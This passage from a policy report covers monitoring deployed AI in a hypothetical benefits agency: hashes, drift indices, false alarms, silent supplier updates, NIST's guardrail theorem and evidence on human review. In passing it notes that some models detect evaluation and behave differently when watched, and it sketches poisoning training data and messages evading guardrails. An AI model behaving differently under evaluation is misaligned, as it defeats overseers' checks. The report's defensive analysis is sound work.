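| The share of right answers | Check cases whose right answer is known | The error rate has doubled | A rare error outside the sample |

An official who reads that a model is "stable" should therefore ask which test it passed. FSTEC's requirement for statistical criteria, for example, could refer to any of the last three tests.

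### Unchanged files

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The invented agency can record the hash of the model it tested and compare it every night with the hash of the running model. If the two hashes differ, the agency is using a model that staff have not tested.

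An intruder who can replace both the model and the recorded hash will pass this check. Digital signatures make that harder, because the person who approves a version signs it with a key that the intruder doesn't have. The Russian testing methodology that Basharin describes includes signatures for versions of the training data and again when an organisation puts a model into operation.

The agency also has to hash everything else that determines the result, such as the threshold, the program that prepares the payroll figures and any standing instructions to a language model. Someone could change the result by lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 without changing the model.

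An unchanged model file can give different answers on a different machine. In a draft standard, ISO/IEC (2025) warns that new hardware may calculate with different precision or in a different order, and recommends measuring the effect before relying on the model. The differences are usually tiny, but if a system proposes suspending someone when their score reaches 0.8, a change from 0.7999 to 0.8001 is enough to trigger the proposal.

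Hashes are least useful for a model that keeps learning while in use, because every update changes the file, so staff can't tell learning from tampering. The draft requires organisations to test such a model on both its new and its earlier data. French law restricts administrative algorithms that revise their own rules. An agency can avoid the problem by training a copy separately and releasing it as a new version once it has passed the tests.

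### Consistent answers

The draft defines stability more narrowly than this report does, as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A perturbation is a change to the input, such as a typing error. The draft is part of a series on the robustness of neural networks by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The series began with TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), a technical report on existing methods. According to Rakhmetov, TR 24029-1 has a Russian counterpart, GOST R 70462.1-2022.

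The second part of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. The invented agency might prove, for example, that changing a particular claimant's recorded income by less than €5 would not affect the result. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, so the 2025 draft covers statistical tests, in which staff try many changes and count the failures. These tests can find faults but can't guarantee that none remain.

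To run a stability test, an agency could copy 1,000 old files, swap two letters of the employer's name in each copy, and score both versions. If the result differs in 12 pairs, the failure rate is 1.2%. The draft requires the agency to set the acceptable rate beforehand and to test perturbations both separately and in realistic combinations. The test is easy to repeat because staff don't need to know the right answer in any of the cases. Under the draft, the organisation's risk assessment determines how often the test is run.

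The agency needs to know the law to decide which changes should not affect the result. For example, an extra €1 of income should change the result if it takes the claimant over the limit. The agency also needs tests in which the result should change, such as doubling the claimant's income, because a model that approved everyone would pass every invariance test.

A language model may give different answers to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, describes AI outputs as typically non-deterministic. If the agency had a language model sort its 10,000 cases twice and 1% came out differently, the treatment of 100 claimants would depend on which run the agency used.

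Running the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces this variation. If the model interprets a letter correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 99% of the time. But if the model misinterprets a legal term in the letter, it will probably do so in all five runs, and the majority answer will also be wrong.

### The population stability index

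*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Lenders developed much of the practice of measuring drift because they learn late whether a model was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers and expects five to default within a year. The bank has to wait a year to count the defaults, but it can immediately compare this month's applicants with those it used to build the model.

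The usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). Staff divide the scores into bands and compare each band's current share of cases with its share in a baseline period:

**PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the invented agency uses three bands:

| Score | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Contribution |
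|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.241 | 0.0362 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | about 0.117 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By the common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 is a warning level, and action is needed at 0.25. The agency's index of 0.117 is just above the warning level.

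That sounds mild for a month in which proposed suspensions doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. Even if they rose to 2,500 and the lowest band shrank to half of all cases, the index would be about 0.216, still below the action level. The formula gives no extra weight to the band in which people may lose their rent support, so the agency should set a separate limit on the number of proposed suspensions.

The levels are conventions. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, notes that they have no statistical justification, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of bands and cases. Sources also differ on the upper level. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2.

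Ba recommends a test that accounts for the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the baseline is fixed, the number of cases multiplied by the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With three bands, the product then exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The agency's 10,000 cases give about 1,166, so chance does not explain the result. A small office with 40 cases and the same shares (22, 10 and 8 cases) would get only 4.7, which could easily be due to chance.

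When the baseline is also a sample, as it often is, the test needs a smaller multiplier. Ba calculates that with five bands and two samples of equal size, using the larger multiplier raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.

At the agency's scale, though, the test is almost too sensitive. With 10,000 cases and a fixed baseline, an index of 0.0006 is already statistically significant, although nobody would notice the difference in practice. Staff can use the test to check whether a change is real, but they still have to decide whether it matters, and the rule of thumb is only a crude guide for that decision.

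### False alarms and hidden causes

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often drift statistics raise false alarms. He drew daily batches at random from the same census data for 30 simulated days, so nothing had drifted. With ten bands and an alarm level of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches contained 50 cases, on about 12 days at 150 cases, on fewer than two at 200 and on none at 300.

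This follows from Ba's formula. If nothing has changed, the average index is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. For ten bands and 50 cases that is 0.18, so chance alone takes the index close to the alarm level. The invented agency receives about 500 cases each working day, enough for a daily check of the whole system. If it also checked each of its 20 local offices daily, at 25 cases per office, staff would get constant false alarms and soon stop reading them. A monthly check of each office would cover 500 cases.

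Checking many things at once also causes false alarms. If the agency tests 14 facts about claimants every day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that day is about 51%, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh found that one method hardly ever raised a false alarm but also detected almost none of the drift he introduced. He changed only people's ages in a single dataset, so the methods might rank differently on benefit claims.

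*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a very small band can dominate the index. If a band grows from 0.1% to 2% of cases, it adds 0.057 to the index. A band that grows from 50% to 52% gains slightly more cases but adds less than 0.001. If a band becomes empty, the index is undefined. When some bands are small, Ba prefers a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it is always defined.

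Staff also can't tell from the index what caused a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the credit records of a whole population for marketing. A model that counts recent credit checks would then rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances had changed. At the invented agency, more scores above 0.8 might mean that more claimants had found work, in which case the additional suspensions proposed by the model would be correct. They might equally mean that the payroll field had changed.

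Changes in the inputs can also offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if a change in one fact about claimants raises scores while a change in another lowers them, the average score may stay the same. The agency should therefore monitor the inputs as well as the scores.

### Right answers

A model can pass all the tests described so far and still be wrong. If it has never handled people with two jobs correctly, its files, answers and mix of scores can stay the same for years, much as Robodebt's averages did. To find such errors, staff have to compare the model's results with correct answers on two sets of cases.

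One check uses a fixed set of old cases that officials have already decided. If an unchanged scoring model got 490 of 500 right last month, it should get the same 490 right today, and any difference shows that something in the system has changed. But if the tax office alters a field in its payroll data, this set won't show it, because the old cases keep the old format. To detect such changes, the agency needs a fresh random sample of cases, which officials decide before they see the model's results.

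The fresh sample has to be fairly large. Suppose staff check 1,000 of the month's 10,000 cases and raise an alarm if they find 30 or more errors. At the normal error rate of 2%, they expect 20 errors and have about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the rate doubles to 4%, they have about a 95% chance of noticing it that month. At ten minutes a case, the check takes 167 hours.

Appeals reveal errors late, although waiting for them would be cheaper. If appeals take three months and the error rate doubles today, the agency will produce about 600 additional wrong results before it has much evidence. Rao and colleagues cite research that finds the correct answers needed to check deployed systems are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated and may behave differently then. An agency that uses a language model could mix test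 cases with real ones, provided it prevents payments to the fictitious claimants.

Counting a model's errors will not expose a small, targeted manipulation. An employee might poison the training data so that 20 fraudulent claims a month score below 0.4 instead of above 0.8. If nothing else changes, the index will be about 0.00005, far too small to distinguish from chance even with 10,000 cases. A random sample of 1,000 of those cases has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 claims, but on average it includes only two, and two more errors among the usual 20 will not raise an alarm. Staff could discover the fraud only by asking why the model made each error. They might then notice that two of the claims share a bank account.

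### Models that a supplier can change

An agency can't hash a model that runs on a supplier's computers. It only sends text and receives an answer, and the supplier may have replaced the model overnight. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers use. An auditor could then read excellent test results for a model that the agency no longer uses.

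*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by repeatedly recording the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words. Despite using a strict test, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

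Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A provider can change how it runs these models, so they might be less stable than customers expect. An agency can rely on the published files for stability only if it runs its own copy and checks the hash.

Many suppliers do not reveal their models' probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses only the words a model returns. It searches for inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to give different answers, because even a tiny change to the model can shift which answer it gives. It detected changes about as well as methods that use more information, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best words-only method.

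Such a method can detect that a model has changed but not whether it has got worse. The change may be a welcome security fix. The invented agency could run the check every morning and, after any change, run its fixed set of old cases before using the model again. It should also use its contract to demand a fixed version and advance notice of updates. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases and to check new features before staff start using them.

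### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof about *guardrails*, the rules and filters that decide which requests an AI system may act on. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every message an attacker might write, and this supports moving from one-off security testing to continuous monitoring and updating.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of what mathematicians can prove from a fixed set of rules. He assumes that people communicate with the system in text and that its owner has a fixed policy on which messages to block. In the main version, messages can be of any length. The argument runs as follows:

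1. There are infinitely many forbidden messages, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Only finitely many computer programs are shorter than a given length n, and each can produce at most one message. Infinitely many forbidden messages therefore need a program longer than n to produce them.
3. Suppose a checking program could prove this about one of these messages. A simple search program could then look through all possible proofs, find that one and print the message.
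4. For a large n, the search program is itself shorter than n. This contradicts what the checker has just proved, so the checker can never prove it.

The proof shows that there are true statements about forbidden messages that no checker can verify. These statements are about how complex a message is, but a guardrail only has to recognise that the message is forbidden. Vassilev concludes that some messages will evade any policy, but he doesn't prove that step separately. A filter that rejected every message would stop all attacks, although it would be useless. The record of successful attacks, such as the competition in which every model failed at least some of the time, is stronger evidence for his practical conclusion than the theorem is.

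He extends the result to real systems, which accept only messages of limited length, and points out that nobody could test every message that fits. But he doesn't estimate how many messages would get through or how hard they would be to find, and his proof gives attackers no method for finding them. For the invented agency, the result matters most if a language model reads claimants' letters, and it applies much less to a model that turns payroll figures into a score.

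The theorem also does not prove that monitoring works. Vassilev counts drift detection among the guardrails, so the same limits apply to it. He writes only that updating the policy with newly discovered attacks "may be effective". He advises organisations to employ testers to search for attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

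The aim is to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose it costs a fraudster €50,000 to find a message that gets a false claim approved, and the agency never pays more than €1,000 automatically. He needs 50 successful claims to recover his costs. If staff notice and block the message after 20, he has lost €30,000. Without the cap, a single claim might have covered his costs.

### After an alarm

One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly. Others wanted organisations to define in advance how large a deviation should trigger a review or correction. The invented agency could adopt these rules:

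| Alarm | Who is told | Automatic authority |
|---|---|---|
| The hash doesn't match the approved version | Security officer, immediately | Software withdraws all of it |
| The supplier's model has changed | Model team, the same day | Withdrawn until the model passes the fixed test |
| The index is between 0.1 and 0.25 | Model team and head of benefits, the next working day | Kept while staff look for the cause |
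| The index is 0.25 or more, or a sample of 1,000 contains at least 30 errors | The official accountable for the system, the same day | Withdrawn for the affected outcomes |

A wrong hash rarely has a harmless explanation, so software can withdraw the model's authority without waiting for a person. But the index can rise moderately for many harmless reasons, so it makes more sense to check a sample of new cases first. If the agency automates 6,000 cases a month, withdrawing the model's authority for a month would give officials 1,000 hours of extra work, and a few such false alarms would lead managers to raise the alarm thresholds.

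Fallback mode starts in the policy engine, which sends the affected outcomes to officials and holds any payments not yet sent. The official on duty should be able to order fallback mode alone, even if the programme manager objects.

Staff then have to re-examine the automatic decisions made since the last successful check. That could be 6,000 decisions if the agency checks its model once a month, or about 300 if it checks daily.

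The agency should test the alarm before relying on it. The ISO/IEC draft recognises that a system may achieve robustness by handing control to an operator when it detects unusual conditions, and treats the quality of that detection as something to measure. Staff could feed a test system a batch of claims with annual incomes entered in the monthly income field, then check whether the alarm goes off and the payments stop.

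Before restoring the model's authority, staff should be able to explain what went wrong and show that they have fixed it. The draft requires a re-evaluation to repeat the original validation and the tests made during operation, and to document how the model and its cases have changed. It also recommends testing with data that represent current use. Otherwise, a model could pass tests on old payroll records but fail on current ones.

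In fallback mode, officials decide every case, so the model can run in the background while staff compare its results with theirs. Suppose the model normally makes errors in 0.5% of the cases that the agency automates, and the agency wants to be confident that the rate is now below 1%. It could compare 2,000 such cases and pass the model if it made no more than 12 errors. A model with a 1% error rate would pass only about 4% of the time, while one still at 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. If officials themselves get 5% of cases wrong, a second official will have to settle roughly 110 disagreements.

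The agency should keep the original baseline until a full re-evaluation justifies a new one. Staff may be tempted to end a drift alarm by making the current month the new baseline, which reduces the index to zero without fixing anything. Comparing each month only with the previous one can also hide gradual drift. If the shares in the worked example had moved from their old to their new values in five equal monthly steps, no monthly index would have reached 0.006, although proposed suspensions would still have doubled.

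The agency can then restore the model's authority in stages, starting with small payments that staff can easily recover. Two people should approve each stage, and at least one of them should not be responsible for the backlog, because the pressure to turn the model back on will be greatest when the backlog is largest.

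## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

An agency that sends suspensions to an official, or switches to fallback mode after an alarm, relies on people to catch the model's errors. But reviewers also reverse correct results, so human approval can either reduce or increase the number of wrong decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

The model gets 200 of the invented agency's 10,000 monthly cases wrong. Suppose officials review every case, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct results. They miss 80 errors and create 98 new ones, which leaves 178 wrong decisions. If they catch only 30% of the errors, they miss 140 and still create 98, which leaves 238 wrong decisions, more than the 200 there would be without review.

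For a model with error rate e, reviewers who catch a share c of the errors and reverse a share f of the correct results produce:

**share of decisions wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f**

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more of the machine's mistakes than they introduce by changing its correct decisions. At an agency where the machine gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions, reviewers must correct more than 49% of the machine's errors (0.01 × 0.98 / 0.02) for review to reduce the total.

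| Errors caught | Correct results reversed | Errors missed | New errors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 60% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 49% | 1% | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| 30% | 1% | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 60% | 3% | 80 | 294 | 374 |

The errors that officials introduce matter so much because the system produces 49 correct results for every wrong one. Officials who caught every error but reversed 1% of the correct results would still leave 98 wrong decisions a month. Reviewing every case for ten minutes takes 1,667 hours a month, so the officials who catch 60% of the system's errors spend about 76 hours for each wrong decision they prevent on net.

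A more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. In the 6,000 high-confidence cases that the agency might automate, the model makes only 30 errors. If officials reversed 1% of the correct results, they would create about 60 new errors, so their review would increase the total even if they caught all 30 of the model's.

A manipulated model has the opposite effect. If an attacker raises the error rate to 10%, the break-even catch rate falls to 9%. The officials who catch only 30% would then reduce 1,000 wrong decisions to 790. They add 38 errors in a normal month and prevent 210 in a month under attack, so on these figures their review reduces errors over the year if attacks affect about two months of it.

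The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If an official misses a mistaken suspension, the claimant may lose her home, but if the official blocks a correct one, the treasury pays for another month. An agency that considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second needs a catch rate of only 4.9%. This is a good reason to review suspensions even with mediocre reviewers, but not to review requests for missing payslips.

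### What happens when people and AI decide together

The broadest evidence on decisions made by people and AI together comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

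The study measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when approving or refusing a suspension.

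The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

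If the invented agency's officials would get 5% of cases wrong by themselves and the model gets 2% wrong, the agency should expect human review of the model's decisions to produce fewer errors than officials alone but more than the model alone. If an attack raises the model's error rate to 10%, the officials are more accurate than the model, and their review should reduce errors. The experiments are therefore evidence against using human approval as routine quality control, but much weaker evidence against using it as a defence against a compromised model.

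Most of these experiments were artificial, and their results varied greatly. They also measured performance on the task, not whether a claimant got a hearing. The AI systems tested date from 2023 or earlier, and with better models, human involvement would lower accuracy on more tasks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants files on people awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on the number. Officials who see a score before reading a file may do the same.

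### Officials with real cases

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated each report from 1 to 20. A fault made the tool calculate some scores from wrong data, often a zero where a family had a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports to see whether workers had noticed the errors.

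The tool marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which hotline workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of the marked reports for investigation, and 57% of those marked only because the score was wrong. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers' suspicions were often justified.

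This is the strongest evidence that officials can catch a model's errors, but workers still followed more than half of the mistaken marks. Some of those investigations may have been sensible anyway, because the score was only one reason to investigate. Below the highest scores, workers did not clearly correct overestimates. Benefits officials mainly face overestimates, because a mistaken suspension starts with a score that is too high.

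De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones. Officials may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, so an agency should measure the two separately.

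Staff at Polish job centres overruled their software much less often. From 2014, the software used 24 pieces of information to place unemployed people in one of three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff had the final say. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* reports that early statistics showed staff changing the result in just under 1% of cases, and later figures were still below 4%.

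Staff followed the software even though, in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. According to AlgorithmWatch, most staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Clerks had to justify changing the computer's result, but not accepting it.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied the scheme through interviews, documents and statistics. They found that staff also worked around the software without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who knew which answers led to which group could choose answers that produced the group the clerk wanted. The official record would then show agreement even though the clerk had made the decision. The low correction rate therefore probably understates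 how often staff disagreed with the software.

Researchers also cannot calculate a catch rate from the Polish figure, because the software added up points and made no prediction they could later check. Nobody knows how many of the uncorrected results were wrong. The Polish record is still good evidence that the power to overrule a computer can go almost unused.

### Newer studies and language models

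The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An agency can easily change how much effort a correction takes. Software discourages refusals if approving a suspension takes one click and refusing it takes a form and three paragraphs.

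Other recent work suggests that laboratory results exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Most of the other nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. The few that found the bias among experts doing familiar work had much weaker evidence.

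That is a small group of studies, and *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, is less reassuring. It reports that decades of research show automation bias affecting experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. The findings may differ partly because the jobs differ. A pilot who watches a reliable system for hours has little to do, while a doctor who examines a patient forms an independent opinion. An official with a queue of proposals to review could be in either position, depending on how the agency organises her work.

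Language models add another difficulty because they can present a wrong answer persuasively. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who judged answers with help from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such judges useful help. If the invented agency's language model wrote a fluent summary of the woman's file and left out her letter about the wrong payroll record, the official would have no reason to look for the letter.

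Much of the new research still uses hypothetical decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used survey scenarios to compare West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked participants to decide made-up parole cases and measured automation bias by how often they agreed with the AI. Agreement alone is a poor measure of automation bias, because a reviewer should agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct.

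The newer studies support the older conclusion that a person's presence is not enough to catch a machine's errors, but they weaken the claim that officials will inevitably trust the machine. However, the field evidence from Pennsylvania and Poland concerns simple scores. Reviewing a language model's reasoning is a different task, and officials may not do it as well as the hotline workers did theirs.

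### Why reviewers let errors through

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It causes two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a suspension despite a recent payslip in the file that contradicts it. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Requiring officials to approve suspensions can prevent only commission errors, because they don't see the cases that the system did not flag.

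The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, makes people ignore a system after they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Officials who have just read about a scandal might reverse 3% of correct results instead of 1%. If they caught 60% of the system's errors, that would leave 374 wrong decisions a month. An agency that urges its reviewers to be sceptical also needs to check how often they reverse correct results.

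Reviewers can also accept advice selectively. In two experiments, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general automation bias and treated algorithms much like human experts, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In an overview of 35 systematic reviews, Zerilli and colleagues likewise found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already suspected, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon.

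Even when a model is fair, the results can be unfair if officials accept its proposals selectively. In research on Kentucky bail decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose the model at the invented agency mistakenly proposes suspending payments to 100 people in each of two groups. If officials catch 60% of the mistakes in one group and 30% in the other, 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second lose their payments. The model made the same number of mistakes in each group, so a test of the model alone would miss the problem.

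Workload reduces the attention that each case gets. Green (2025), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Errors are also rare, so reviewers get much more practice at approving than at refusing. At a 2% error rate, an official who spends ten minutes on each case meets about one error in every eight hours of reading, and nobody tells her which case it was.

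Reviewers can't detect some errors if they have only the information the model had. Michigan's investigators, for example, couldn't detect the errors caused by averaging wages. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did better partly because they could hear the original report and open the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's history as zero, they could still find the correct history in the database.

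Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on performance from showing people either an explanation or the AI's confidence, although explanations are a common answer to this problem. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

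Fear of blame also makes reviewers more likely to accept the model's result. An official who wrongly overrules the model has made a visible personal mistake, but if she accepts a wrong result, she can blame the model. The Polish rule that clerks had to justify only their changes to the result strengthened the incentive to accept it.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they can shift blame from the people who chose a faulty system to the frontline staff expected to correct it. If officials at the invented agency miss 80 errors because they have ten minutes per case, the manager who set that limit is at least as responsible as they are.

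### What makes a review meaningful

An official needs information, time, competence and authority to review a decision meaningfully. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, likewise says review should be timely, competent and more than token. An agency can write these conditions into a procedure and still not know whether officials catch the machine's errors, so it also has to measure how well they catch them.

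To make an **independent first judgment**, the official reads the file and records her decision before the software shows her the model's, so she can't anchor on it. If her error rate is 5%, the model's is 2%, and their errors are independent, then in 10,000 cases a month they will disagree in about 680 and both be wrong in 10. If a second official settles the disagreements and gets 10% of them wrong, the agency would make 78 wrong decisions a month, fewer than half the 178 it would make under ordinary review.

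The gain depends on the official and the model making independent errors. If the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name, both may make the same mistake. They will then agree, so no second official will see the case. Deciding every case from scratch also uses up most of the time the agency hoped to save. The agency could reserve this procedure for suspensions.

The evidence for having reviewers make their own judgment first is mostly indirect. This step is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a group of designs that make users think before they accept an output. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists these designs among the techniques meant to reduce overreliance. Zerilli and colleagues warn that users may like a system less the more attention it demands, so managers should expect complaints and pressure to remove the extra step.

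Staff can test officials by adding old cases with deliberately wrong proposals to their queue and counting how many they catch. If officials catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which includes the break-even rate of 49%. With 200 test cases and the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The agency could add 50 a month for four months, because adding 200 in one month would double the number of errors officials see and might make them unusually alert.

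The fault in Allegheny County worked like an accidental planted-error test. It showed that researchers can learn a great deal from known errors, but it is not evidence that regular testing improves reviewers. Tests also cover only the errors that staff think of. Michigan's agency would have been unlikely to plant averaged wages as a test error, because it regarded averaging as correct.

**Override statistics.** The number of reversals is easy to collect and easy to misread, as four hypothetical teams of reviewers show.

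| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Total reversals | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 60% of errors | 120 | 98 | 218 | 178 |
| Catch 30% of errors | 60 | 98 | 158 | 238 |
| Reverse 2% of cases at random | 4 | 196 | 200 | 392 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The team that reverses cases at random produces the worst results, even though its reversal rate is exactly 2%, the same as the model's error rate. A manager who set a target of 2% would encourage random reversals. However, a very low rate does prove that officials are missing errors. If they reverse only 1% of cases, they correct at most 100 of the 200 errors, even if every reversal is right. To learn more, the agency has to have other officials check samples of both the reversals and the approvals.

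**Time per case.** A 20-second approval suggests that nobody read the file, but a ten-minute one is weak evidence that the official did, since she may have spent the time on something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the records helped the hotline workers, and they cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on a machine. These findings don't establish how many minutes a benefits case needs. The agency could find out by giving officials test cases with different time limits and comparing the share of errors they catch.

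Polish clerks could change the software's result, but many feared what would happen if they did. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a marked report, yet workers and supervisors dropped about a third of them. The formal rule was stricter in Allegheny, so the difference probably came partly from how managers treated disagreement. Zerilli and colleagues found that making decision-makers accountable seems to reduce automation bias. The agency should hold officials accountable for approvals as well as refusals, for example by asking for a short reason in a random sample of both.

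An official should also be able to postpone a decision. If she suspects that a payroll record is wrong but isn't sure, having to approve or refuse right away forces her to guess. She could instead keep the payments going for a week and ask for a payslip. This would reduce both the errors she misses and the correct results she reverses, though it would add work.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline workers had learned to make decisions before the county introduced its tool, and they wonder whether later recruits would do as well. An agency could have new officials decide cases without the model for some months before they start using it. Some evidence from simulated trials also suggests that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy makes them rely on it less. Such a warning would have to be true, so it would be harder to give about a model that is right 98% of the time.

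### Whether to keep individual review

Requirements for human review are spreading even though the evidence for them is mixed. Spatola writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy. Critics want governments to rely less on human review.

Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, give evidence that any human review it plans will work, and get public approval before using it. The invented agency would have to test, before launch, what share of the algorithm's errors its officials catch. If they caught 30%, the agency couldn't present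 their approval as a safeguard.

Where a system performs substantially better than people, Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring operators from interfering with its output and giving people the parts of the work that need empathy or judgment. A model might calculate the woman's income, and an official might decide whether a temporary rise justified stopping her rent support. This fits the finding that people worsen the results of a system that outperforms them. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks in advance, and the average gain in those was not statistically significant.

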